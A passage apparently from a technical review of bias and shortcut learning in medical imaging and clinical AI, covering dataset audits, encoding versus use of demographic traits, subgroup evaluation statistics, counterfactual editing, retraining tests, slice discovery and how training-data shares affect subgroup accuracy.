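Even a utility as small as 0.05 would let someone who knew only the attribute guess the label correctly about 63% of the time, instead of 50%, if the attribute and label each had two equally common values. To translate utility into possible harm, Drenkow and colleagues use AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well a model ranks cases. In the skin-lesion tests described earlier, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant lesion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one.

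To estimate the worst-case loss in AUC from an attribute, researchers add an obvious artificial mark to the training images and link it to the label about as strongly as the real attribute. They then train a model and test it twice, once with the mark linked to the label as before and once with the link reversed, so that every benign image has the mark and no malignant one does. The estimated loss is the difference in AUC between the two tests. It was about 0.2 at the utility of the top three attributes, so a model with an AUC of 0.9 could fall to 0.7. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since a real camera trace is harder to see than an obvious mark, and a new clinic is unlikely to reverse the link completely. The losses for year, height and width should also not be added together, because all three probably reflect the same cameras and clinics.

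The second dataset consisted of 5,201 short extracts from medical notes at Johns Hopkins. Annotators had judged whether doctors used words such as "claims" in a way that stigmatised the patient, as in "the patient claims to brush their teeth", or innocently, as in "insurance claims". The three tasks covered doubts about a patient's credibility, compliance with treatment, and appearance or demeanour. For the last two, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex.

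Race and sex still matter because both were linked to specialty. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that learned to treat notes from one specialty differently would therefore treat these groups differently, even if it never identified anyone's race or sex. A developer who checked only demographic attributes would have missed specialty, the more likely route to unequal treatment.

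The third dataset had records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, with 40 attributes and a label for whether the patient survived. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values. For example, the table used a negative number for a missing temperature, which any model could learn to recognise. Drenkow and colleagues estimate a worst-case loss of up to 0.2 AUC for some attributes.

This result needs more interpretation than the one for skin images. The attributes were part of the input, so it is not surprising that models could detect them. Some, such as ventilator use, also indicate how ill a patient is. A missing laboratory result is more suspect, because hospitals differ in when they order tests, and a pattern of missing results that predicts death in one hospital may not do so in another.

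### Missing attributes, crude groups and false alarms

G-AUDIT can score only recorded attributes. HAM10000 lacks skin types, so Pavlak and colleagues had to add information published by other researchers to audit it. They ranked the data source as the greatest concern, followed by skin type, rulers and ink markings. In ISIC 2019, however, skin colour had no utility, so a result for one dataset may not hold for another.

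Developers can use a classifier to infer a missing attribute, but its errors distort the results most for small groups. Suppose 5% of images show darker skin and the classifier is right 90% of the time for both groups. It will correctly label 4.5% of the images "darker" and wrongly label another 9.5% the same way. The group will appear to make up 14% of the dataset, and about two-thirds of the images assigned to it will not belong there. An audit could then miss that the group is underrepresented because the mislabeled images inflate its count.

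Crude categories can also hide bias. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which describes tools for finding shortcuts in medical images, compared white patients with everyone else because some groups had too few patients. The paper acknowledges that this may hide patterns specific to Black, Asian or Hispanic patients.

A dataset can have a low utility score for an attribute and still contain too few examples of a group. Suppose a dataset has 950 lesions on lighter skin and 50 on darker skin, and 20% of the lesions in each group are malignant. Knowing the skin colour then doesn't help predict the label, so its utility is exactly 0. But the dataset contains only 10 malignant lesions on darker skin, which is far too few for a model to learn from. ISIC 2019 could have the same shortage despite its utility of 0 for skin colour, so developers need to count the examples in each group as well as run the audit.

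Scoring attributes one at a time can also miss combinations. Suppose hospital A uses a flash only for malignant lesions and hospital B only for benign ones, and both contribute equal numbers of each. Neither attribute alone helps predict the label, but the two together determine it completely. Testing pairs of attributes would find this, but it requires many more tests and produces more false alarms.

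Some audit tools raise false alarms. When *SHORTKIT-ML* ran its detectors on artificial data with no shortcut, several of them reported one every time. A developer can check for this by randomly shuffling the recorded attribute among the examples and repeating the audit, since any shortcut the tool still reports is an artefact of the tool.

### What documentation has to record

Most of these checks are impossible if the creators of a dataset discard information about where each example came from. Several projects have tried to standardise what creators record. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, a form on which creators answer set questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and what it is suitable for. Under the STANDING Together recommendations, which are specific to health data, creators should describe the groups in a dataset,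 which groups are missing, and how they recorded attributes such as ethnicity.

A general description is enough for a reader to judge whether a dataset might suit a purpose. Running the checks takes more detail:

| Check | What the creators need to record |
|---|---|
| Group shares | The intended population, the definition of each group, and whether people described themselves or someone else classified them |
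| Losses during processing | Each group's numbers before and after every exclusion |
| Labels and missing values | Who or what supplied each label, and why a value is missing |
| Dataset classification | Original image sizes and file formats, and every filter or resizing step |
| G-AUDIT | Source, device, date and group for each example, not only the totals |

The requirement in the last row is the hardest to meet. A published table may show that 5% of patients have darker skin and that 20% of lesions are malignant, but nobody can calculate the utility of skin colour from those two figures. Individual records make the calculation possible but also make it easier to identify people, and law or consent may restrict what a dataset's creators can collect or share. The creators could run the audit themselves and publish the scores, but outsiders would have to trust those scores.

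Dataset creators do not always supply even basic facts about their data. *Assessing the documentation of publicly available medical image and signal datasets* (Galanty, Luitse and colleagues, 2024) introduces BEAMRAD, a tool for judging how well such documentation covers possible sources of bias. Reporting on finished products can also be incomplete. Osaka Metropolitan University (2026) announced a review of how developers of commercial radiology software report results for demographic groups. The review's lead author, Shannon Walston, called the problem systemic and asked researchers and regulators to encourage more thorough reporting.

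## How can one tell whether a detected pattern affects the results?

Suppose rulers appear more often in photographs of malignant lesions than in those of benign ones. The pattern is then *present* in the dataset. A network trained on the photographs may also *encode* it, meaning that someone could tell from the network's internal numbers whether a photograph contains a ruler. The network *uses* the pattern only if its predictions depend on the ruler. A dataset audit such as G-AUDIT cannot establish whether a model uses a pattern, and Drenkow and colleagues describe its results as hypotheses. Developers have to test the trained model to find out.

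### Why encoding does not prove use

In the best-known example of encoding, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (*Reading Race*, 2021) trained networks to recognise patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists cannot do. The AUC for Black patients was 0.95 to 0.99, and at least 0.96 on X-rays from other hospitals. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of at most 0.55 and disease labels at most 0.61, so neither explains the result.

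The team then froze a network trained to detect disease and trained only a new final layer to predict race from the network's internal numbers. This layer predicted race with an AUC of 0.86. They concluded that disease models are likely to learn cues related to race and to use them in their decisions.

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) showed that this conclusion does not follow. The researchers ran the same test on several frozen networks, using CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford.

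| Frozen network | AUC for recognising Black patients |
|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in white patients only | 0.79 |
| Trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs | 0.78 |
| Not trained at all (random numbers) | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network had never processed an X-ray, so it cannot have learned a link between race and disease. The new final layer still learned to recognise race from the network's general-purpose features.

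A network's final layer multiplies each internal number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one number tracks fluid around the lungs and another tracks race. A final layer that predicts disease could give the race number a weight of zero, while a new layer trained to predict race from the same numbers would give it a large weight. Glocker and colleagues compare the frozen-network test to a diagnostic test that never misses a case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

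### Scoring each group separately

Disaggregated evaluation, which measures a model's results separately for each group, is the easiest test to run but gives the weakest evidence of why groups fare differently. Glocker and colleagues set a disease model's threshold so that it wrongly declared 20% of all sick patients healthy. For Black patients, the rate was 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston. When the team resampled the test sets so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and rate of disease, these gaps almost disappeared, so they had mostly reflected who was in the test data. A gap in detecting pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, remained.

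*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that even equal scores across groups are an unreliable sign of fairness when the data accurately reflect an unequal world. If selection bias affected the data, comparing groups' scores may be invalid unless the developer makes explicit assumptions about how the bias arose.

**Small groups.** The 95% margin of error for an accuracy p measured on n cases is about

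1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For an accuracy of 80% on 50 cases, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 11 percentage points either way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

The formula fails for very small groups. If a model is right about all 10 members of a group, the formula gives a margin of zero. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing cases from the sample, also gives zero, because every redraw contains only correct answers. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns against relying on the bootstrap for extremely small samples. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative, gives a range of 72% to 100% for this group.

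Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a model serves 20 groups equally well and a developer tests each one for a difference at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a level of 0.25% for each group. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, even if the groups overlap, but it makes real problems harder to detect. With 50 cases, a group's accuracy would have to differ from an expected 80% by about 17 percentage points, instead of 11, to raise an alarm.

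A finding of "no significant gap" is weak evidence that no gap exists for a small group. *meval* (2025) describes software for disaggregated evaluation that lets users set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes they combine. These limits make the results more stable but leave out the smallest groups. *SureMap* (2024) improves the estimates for small groups by also using data from other groups, or from other organisations that have tested the same model. Pooling data this way works best when the groups resemble one another, which is hard to check for those with the least data. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes measures of fairness that reward developers for collecting more data.

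### Testing on data from another hospital

Shortcuts often fail on data from a new source, so testing on such data can reveal problems that the original test data don't. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on X-rays from other sources. Models that were more accurate on MIMIC-CXR were usually more accurate on the other X-rays, but models that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR often weren't fairer on the others. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute they examined, models with smaller gaps between groups on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps on the other X-rays.

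A model trained on CheXpert wrongly declared sick women and sick men healthy at almost the same rate when tested on CheXpert data. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points that testing on CheXpert alone could not have revealed.

Testing a model on data from a new source rarely identifies the cause of a failure, because the data differ in many ways at once. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) cites a model whose AUC fell from 0.87 on CheXpert to 0.74 on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The model may have relied on a shortcut that the NIH images lack, but the patients, equipment and labelling also differed.

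### Collapsed lungs with and without chest drains

A more targeted test compares cases that have the suspected feature with cases that do not. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a tube called a chest drain. The drain is visible on later X-rays, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues tested a network on NIH X-rays. Its AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall figure was closer to the better result because 80% of the cases had drains. Patients with drains were already being treated, so the model was worse at finding the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since an untreated collapse can be fatal.

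*Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) compared only small collapses, which makes it less likely that models did better on patients with drains because those patients had larger, more visible collapses. Most models classified small collapses well when a drain was present. Without a drain, every model did no better than chance when the researchers trained only a final layer on its frozen features. Other differences between treated and untreated patients could still contribute, since nobody assigned the drains at random.

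### Editing the feature in the input

Editing avoids this problem by comparing two versions of the same case. If the only difference between two X-rays is a pacemaker, any change in the prediction must come from the pacemaker.

In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) trained three networks to detect an enlarged heart, each on data with a different link between pacemakers and the condition. They then used an image generator to remove pacemakers from X-rays with them and add pacemakers to X-rays without them. The last column shows the average size of the change in predicted probability, whether up or down.

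| Share of enlarged hearts with a pacemaker in training | AUC on data with the same link | AUC on balanced data | Average change after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| 50% (no link) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

The network that scored best on its own kind of data scored worst on balanced data, and editing affected it most. Removing a pacemaker from an image lowered its predicted probability by 0.40 on average.

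Even the network trained on balanced data changed its predictions by 0.12 when the images were edited. Its increases and decreases almost cancelled out, so the change was probably a side effect of editing rather than a sign that the network used pacemakers. Developers should therefore check the direction of the changes as well as their size. They can also edit an irrelevant part of each image to measure how much editing alone disturbs the predictions.

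The main weakness of this method is that the generator may remove signs of heart disease along with the pacemaker if it learned from images in which the two occur together. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by confining the changes to a small part of the image. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) still warns that an edit can alter another finding or move a medical device. Editing is easier in tables or text, where a developer can change a single value or word. It is hardest for features spread across a whole image, such as the traces left by a particular scanner.

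### Retraining without the pattern

Retraining gives the most direct evidence of how a pattern in the training data affects a model. The developer removes or balances the pattern, trains a new model in the same way, and compares the two on the same test cases. Both training sets should be the same size, because a smaller dataset can itself make a model worse. If balancing removes 3,000 images, the comparison model should be trained with 3,000 random images removed. The developer should also repeat the training several times, because results vary from run to run. When Rolf and colleagues removed the all-benign study SONIC from their skin-lesion data, the dataset shrank by 44% and the model improved, so the loss of data cannot explain the change.

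In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) both retrained networks and controlled what the networks encoded. Patients with pleural effusion in their X-ray data were on average 3 years older than the others. The team dropped selected examples to make a biased dataset with an age difference of 11 years and a balanced one in which age and effusion were no longer linked.

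One study trained 125 networks on each dataset and gave every network a second task, predicting the patient's age. Rewarding or penalising success at this task to different degrees made some networks encode age strongly and others weakly. If the networks use age as a shortcut, those that encode it less should treat patients of different ages more equally.

| Training data | AUC for effusion | Correlation between error in predicting age and unequal performance |
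|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.882 | −0.22 |
| Biased | 0.901 | −0.67 |
| Balanced | 0.883 | 0.12 (not significant) |

A negative correlation means that networks with less information about age were fairer. This link was strong only with the biased data. That data also produced the highest AUC, so a developer who looked only at overall scores would have chosen the networks with the worst shortcut.

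The experiment also distinguishes encoding a trait from using it. Among networks that could predict age to within about 9 years, performance differed by an average of 47% per decade of age with the biased data and 1.6% with the balanced data. Yang and colleagues found larger gaps between groups in models that encoded demographic traits more strongly, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82, but they compared models trained on the same dataset. Encoding a trait seems to do much less harm when the training data don't link it to the label.

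A skin model was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, and acne was strongly linked to age in its training data, which looks like a typical shortcut. But changing how strongly the model encoded age had no significant effect on the gap in sensitivity (correlation −0.18, p = 0.07), so Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the cause. That correlation is nearly as strong as the −0.22 that they count as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-rays, so neither conclusion is secure. The contrast between the biased and balanced X-ray data is much more convincing.

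### Searching for badly served subsets

These tests require someone to suspect a feature first. When nobody has recorded the relevant attribute, developers can search for groups of similar cases on which the model does badly, a technique called slice discovery. A program represents each case as a list of numbers, clusters similar cases and ranks the clusters by error. A person then checks whether the cases in each of the worst clusters have something in common.

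Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on the collapsed-lung cases. Only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The same method did not usefully separate known subsets in a collection of bone X-rays.

Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, used such a search to investigate why models detect collapsed lungs better in one sex than the other. Balancing the training data by sex had not removed this gap. The search pointed to chest drains, visible in 49.5% of men with collapsed lungs and 42.8% of women in the NIH data. On CheXpert, the gap was significant in the ordinary test data (p < 0.001) but not when men and women had drains equally often (p > 0.1). A gap may remain, but the result suggests that drains explain much of the original difference.

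More recent methods find larger failures, though some of these are less informative than they appear. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) first added artificial hospital tags to X-rays, and their search correctly estimated how well a model did on the hidden groups. On unaltered X-rays, it found groups with less than 60% accuracy, compared with about 90% for most groups. In a skin-lesion collection, it found a group of 738 lesions, all but 17 of them benign, on which accuracy was 5%.

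The last result is partly built into the method, which groups cases by the model's predictions as well as by appearance. In a collection with very few malignant lesions, any cluster of lesions that the model calls malignant will consist mostly of false alarms, so the model's accuracy on it will be low. Such a cluster is useful only if its lesions also share something a developer can act on. The clusters in this collection tended to match visible features such as a lesion's colour and area.

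Searches also find groups on which a model appears to do badly only by chance. If a model is right 80% of the time and someone divides 1,000 cases at random into 20 groups of 50, the worst group will typically score about 70%. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which concerns audits of language models, therefore treats the results of such searches as candidates until they are confirmed. Researchers can check them by finding the groups in one part of the data and measuring the model's performance on those groups in another, as Bissoto and colleagues did.

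Explanations of the groups need checking too. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *CB-SLICE* that many methods use a separate language model to describe a group, and that this description may be unrelated to why the tested model failed. Their alternative works on models that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin", and then use these to predict the label. It recovers well-known biases better than earlier methods. However, it can explain a failure only in terms of concepts the model already has, and success with known biases is limited evidence that it will find unknown ones.

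### One gap, three possible causes

Suppose that a model detects 90% of the cases of a disease in one group and 70% in another. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, describe three ways in which groups in a medical dataset can differ, and any of them could produce this gap:

- *How common the disease is.* If fewer members of the second group have the disease in the training data, the model may give them lower scores, so that fewer sick patients exceed the threshold.
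- *How the disease looks.* If doctors scan the second group at an earlier stage, the signs may be fainter.
- *How people label it.* If doctors apply a looser definition to the second group, some of the "missed" patients may not have the disease.

The dataset alone cannot show which causal explanation of a pattern is right, because opposing explanations can fit the same data. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) works through three such explanations for a chest X-ray model and notes that each would lead the model to rely on the patient's sex.

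The remedy also depends on whether the difference is legitimate. Jones and colleagues give an example of each kind:

| Difference between groups | Legitimate | Illegitimate | Remedy for the illegitimate case |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common the disease is | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics distorts the disease rates in the data | Collect more data, rebalance it, or discourage the model from using the group |
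| How the disease looks | Breast density differs between women and men | Regions refer patients for ultrasound at different stages | Collect better data |
| How people label it | Doctors consider age when they diagnose osteoporosis | Software labels reports more accurately in one language than another | Relabel all cases by one standard |

In the legitimate cases, ordinary training is usually appropriate, and forcing a model to ignore age could make it worse at predicting Alzheimer's disease.

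As a rough guide, Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the difference would still exist in an unbiased place where people might use the model. This is partly a moral question, because unequal access to care may well persist in the hospital that buys the model, but that does not make it legitimate. Real datasets can contain several of these differences at once, and in 2023 the team knew of no image-analysis method that could preserve the legitimate ones while removing the others.

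### Keep, fix, restrict or abandon?

A developer who finds a harmful shortcut may be able to fix the model without new images. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a network on X-rays in which 75% of collapsed lungs and 25% of the other cases had a drain. On sick patients without drains and healthy patients with them, the network's AUC was 0.23, which is worse than chance because it usually ranked the healthy patients above the sick ones.

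Kina and Petersen then adjusted the predictions separately for images with and without drains. If half of the training images show a collapsed lung, then 75% of those with a drain do, and 25% of those without. An X-ray with no other evidence would therefore get a prediction of 75% with a drain or 25% without. Dividing the odds by three for images with drains, and multiplying them by three for the rest, brings both predictions to 50%. They used a more flexible version, and the AUC became 0.73 whether or not the drain indicated the correct diagnosis. The network had therefore learned real signs of a collapsed lung, but the drains had outweighed them. The test used only 100 images, and the method works only if someone records whether each new X-ray shows a drain.

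The evidence supports the following sequence of decisions:

1. **Keep a legitimate pattern.** If the pattern will hold wherever people use the model, and there is a good reason to use it, keep it and check the model's calibration in each group.
2. **Test whether the model uses any other pattern.** Edit the feature if possible, and otherwise retrain. Keep the model if the margin of error rules out a harmful effect. If the result is merely non-significant, collect more test cases.
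3. **Fix the cause.** Rebalance a distorted sample, relabel inconsistent cases, collect better images or recalibrate the predictions. Then repeat the test on cases that played no part in the fix, including some from a new source. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) reports such a check for a collapsed-lung model built by AI coding agents. The share of false alarms that came from images with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains played no role.
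4. **Restrict the model if it works only for some cases.** Staff must be able to recognise the excluded cases before they use the model, and those patients need another route to a diagnosis. A model that fails on X-rays without drains should not screen untreated patients, even if its overall score is high.
5. **Abandon the model if no safe restriction exists.** This applies when the failures affect the people the model is meant for, when staff cannot recognise the affected cases in advance, or when nobody can obtain labels reliable enough to test a fix.

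## When does adding data from an under-represented group help it?

Adding examples from a small group that a model serves badly has had mixed results in experiments. In some, the model's error on the group falls steadily as examples are added. In others, the group's share of the data hardly matters, or the extra examples make the model worse for the people the developer wanted to help. Much of the difference depends on how much the model has to learn about the group that it cannot learn from everyone else's data, and on whether the new examples resemble the people the model will serve.

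### Own examples, shared examples and a floor

In 2021 Rolf and colleagues proposed a formula for a model's error on a group:

error ≈ σ²/(n_g^p) + τ²/(n^q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the total number across all groups. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments.

Only the group's own examples reduce the σ term, and the exponent p sets how fast. Halving the term takes twice as many of these examples if p is 1, four times as many if p is 0.5, and 32 times as many if p is 0.2. Examples from any group reduce the τ term. No amount of data reduces the floor, δ, which may exist because some labels are wrong or the input lacks necessary information.

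For example, suppose blood pressure rises with age at the same rate in two groups, but one group starts from a higher level. Records from both groups help a model estimate the rate, but only a group's own records help it estimate that group's starting level.

Suppose a group supplies n_g = 100 of the n = 10,000 training examples, and the model's error on that group, in percentage points, is 100/√n_g + 200/√n + 5. The error is then 10 + 2 + 5 = 17%. Adding 300 examples from the group lowers it to about 12%, while adding 300 from other people leaves it at about 17%.

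### The best share for the whole population

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed number of examples between groups to minimize the average error over the population. Assume that the groups differ only in prevalence (γ), so σ and p are the same for all of them.

1. The total n is fixed, so the τ term and the floor do not depend on the division. The part that does is the sum of γ × σ²/(n_g^p) over the groups.
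2. One more example from a group reduces this sum by about p × γ × σ²/(n_g^(p+1)).
3. At the best division, this gain is the same for every group. Otherwise, replacing an example from a low-gain group with one from a high-gain group would reduce the error further.
4. So γ/(n_g^(p+1)) is equal across groups, which means that n_g is proportional to γ^(1/(1+p)).

This is power allocation with a power of 1/(1+p). With p = 1, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply √0.1/(√0.1 + √0.9) = 25% of the examples, as in the earlier 90/10 example. Neyman's rule for estimating an average would give that group only 10% if both groups were equally variable. Over-representing a minority can therefore lower the average error across the whole population, as well as the minority's own error.

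The best share depends heavily on the constants. With p = 0.2 it is only about 14%, because extra examples help so slowly that shifting them between groups gains little. If p is 1 but the smaller group's σ² is four times the larger group's, the best share rises to 40%. The formula also assumes that examples from other groups never do harm, which is false for SONIC, a skin-lesion study in the same researchers' data that contains only benign lesions.

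Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas on photographs of animals and vehicles, skin lesions from older and younger patients, reviews of history and fantasy books, records of online students, and census records of women and men. They kept the size of each training set constant and varied the split between two groups. These experiments isolated the effect of the training data, whereas the re-audit of commercial face classifiers could not show what the companies had changed.

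In every dataset, average error was lowest when the training data included some examples from both groups. For skin lesions, the average error rose sharply when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20% of the data. The estimated exponents were about 0.5 for the animals and vehicles, but only 0.13 and 0.20 for the two age groups in the skin-lesion data. In the three datasets without images, the total number of examples mattered more than the number from each group. The models were small image networks, random forests and logistic regressions, so the estimates are unlikely to apply to today's large pretrained models.

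The average error often changes little over a wide range of splits, and this seems to remain true with more groups. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, studied datasets with four groups, such as water birds and land birds, each photographed against water or land. In their mathematical model, an even split gives an average accuracy of 92.1% across the groups, and a tenth of the splits they tried reach at least 91.8%. They then trained models on 343 splits of each real or semi-artificial dataset, and many uneven splits did about as well as the even one. A developer who cannot balance the groups perfectly may therefore lose very little average accuracy.

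### When a group's share makes no difference

In *Representation Invariance and Allocation* (December 2025, later revised), Alloula, Jones and colleagues tried to explain why a group's share of the training data matters much more in some cases than in others. They trained a model on a random part of a dataset, then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on eleven sets of equal size, in which a group's share rose from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. They did this for many ways of dividing chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments into two groups.

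The table shows the estimated gain in a group's balanced accuracy, in percentage points, as its share goes from 0 to 100%.

| Groups | Fine-tuning the final layer only | Fine-tuning the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, by source of the image | 2.0 | 12.9 |
| Comments that do or don't mention sexual orientation | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Skin lesions, by place on the body | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| X-rays from the front or the side | 0.1 | 3.4 |
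| X-rays from portable or fixed scanners | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| X-rays of women or men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| X-rays of white or non-white patients | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Skin lesions, divided at random | −0.1 | −1.0 |

The random division should have no effect, so its result of −1.0 suggests that differences of about a point can be noise. A gain near zero also does not mean that a group's data is unnecessary, because the first round of training had already included both groups. When the team trained models from scratch instead of fine-tuning only the final layer, the effects on the model's loss were roughly ten times larger.

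The team tested three common explanations for these differences. The first, that extra examples help most when the group was scarce in the first round of training, failed in all three datasets. The other two, that they help most when the model starts out less accurate for the group or when the group's labels are unbalanced, did not hold consistently. But the team goes a little too far in dismissing initial accuracy, since groups with lower initial accuracy did benefit significantly more in the X-rays and the comments, though not in the skin lesions.

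Alloula and colleagues propose instead that a group's share of the training data matters when the model represents the groups separately. If a network computes similar internal values for sick women and sick men, and for healthy women and healthy men, then what its final layer learns from one sex also works for the other.

The team measured the separation with the total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If an internal number is high for 30% of sick women and 50% of sick men, and low for the rest, the distance is half of (0.2 + 0.2), or 0.2. They calculated this distance for each internal number and took the average.

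In the clearest example, a network learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, with each digit coloured red or green. The task requires distinguishing a 3 from an 8, but colour is irrelevant to it. The network's internal representation separated digits below five from the rest about twice as strongly as it separated red from green. In fine-tuning, accuracy on the low or high digits dropped sharply when that group's share of the data was small, while the share of red digits made almost no difference.

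In the real datasets, groups with greater separation tended to be more sensitive to their share of the training data. The correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when the team fine-tuned whole models or trained them from scratch, but each dataset had only four to ten real divisions to compare. The prediction also held for two large pretrained X-ray models. Balancing the fine-tuning data by X-ray view or scanner type raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while balancing it by gender or race had little effect.

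The team also tried to reduce the separation directly by penalising it during training. Sensitivity to group shares disappeared, but overall accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.7%. This is only weak evidence that separation causes the sensitivity, because the penalty may also have removed useful medical information.

### What the theorem covers

Alloula and colleagues proved a limit for models that share the same internal numbers and differ only in their final layer. If the distance between two groups with the same label is at most ε, then a group's accuracy under the two models differs by at most

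2ε + the difference in overall accuracy.

With ε = 0.02 and overall accuracies half a point apart, the group's accuracy can differ by at most 4.5 points, because changing the final layer affects groups with similar internal representations in similar ways. New data may still raise accuracy for both groups, but it cannot help one much more than the other.

The proposal's claim that a group's share matters whenever the distance is large rests on the correlations, because the theorem does not prove it. The theorem also does not cover training that changes the internal numbers, as full fine-tuning does, although the experiments suggest a similar pattern there.

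The limit is also hard to apply. The theorem is based on the distance between complete lists of internal numbers, but the team measured each number separately. Two groups can match on every number and still differ in how the numbers combine, so the measured average may be too low to guarantee the limit. In small samples, however, chance differences inflate the estimate. Even the random division of skin lesions had a distance above 0.25, which gives a limit of more than 50 points and rules out almost nothing. The measurement is therefore least reliable for the rare groups that developers worry about most.

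### Adding patients from other hospitals

In the fine-tuning experiments, every extra example from one group replaced an example from the other. Usually, a hospital can instead enlarge its dataset, but only with records from elsewhere. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) studied this in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, using intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients and tested it on 400 others. They then added 1,000 patients from another hospital, or 1,000 more from the same one as a control.

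With logistic regression, there was no significant link between the change in a racial group's share of the training data and the change in accuracy for that group. Adding only patients from that group did not reliably help either, and the number of patients added did not predict the benefit. At one hospital, extra data from any source improved accuracy for white and Black patients but reduced it for patients recorded as "other". The exception was an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, where a larger share of Black patients in the training data was associated with better accuracy for them.

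These results show that the effect of adding data is unpredictable, but they are weaker evidence that a group's share has no effect, because some groups were tiny. At one hospital, Black patients made up 1.7% of the records, so a test on 400 patients would include about seven of them, and one changed prediction would move their accuracy by around 14 percentage points. The researchers repeated each test on five splits of the data, which reduces but does not eliminate this noise.

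Tan and colleagues suggest that differing outcome rates explain much of the unpredictability. Suppose 10% of a group's patients die in the hospital that will use the model, but 30% die in the hospital that supplies the extra records, because it admits sicker people. If the recorded measurements do not fully reflect how ill patients are, the added records will make the model overestimate the group's risk, so it becomes worse for the group even though the group's share of the data has grown.

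The researchers measured this with the gap between the share of patients for whom a model predicts an outcome and the share who actually have it. When added data reduced this gap for a minority group, the model's accuracy for that group tended to improve. Part of that link is arithmetic, because the error rate can't be lower than the gap. If a model predicts death for 10% of a group and 20% die, it must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. Measuring the gap requires patients from the group whose outcomes are known, at the hospital that will use the model, so a developer who can calculate the gap could usually measure the accuracy directly.

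They then recalibrated the models with isotonic regression, which never reverses the order of the predictions. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, middle and worst choice of hospital to add. Each arrow points from the result without recalibration to the result with it.

| Patients | Best hospital | Middle hospital | Worst hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
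| Black | 4.2 → 3.4 | 0.6 → 1.5 | −4.1 → −5.9 |
| White | 2.3 → 2.8 | 0.7 → 2.2 | −3.4 → 1.2 |
| Other | 6.1 → 8.7 | 1.2 → 0.1 | −3.4 → −13.0 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that combining added data with recalibration generally works best. The combination gave the largest gains for white patients and patients in the "other" category, but it made the worst choices of added data much more harmful for the two minority groups. One likely reason is that they recalibrated on only 200 patients, most of them white, from the same mixture of hospitals as the training data. Recalibrating on patients from the hospital that will use the model, with enough from each group, should be safer. The gains for the best hospital may also be partly luck, because the researchers picked it using the test results.

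### Weights, resampling and worst-group training

A developer who cannot collect new data can make a group's existing examples count for more, although this adds no information. A weight of 10 multiplies an example's contribution to the training error by 10. Oversampling has much the same effect by repeating the example 10 times. Undersampling instead discards examples from the larger group.

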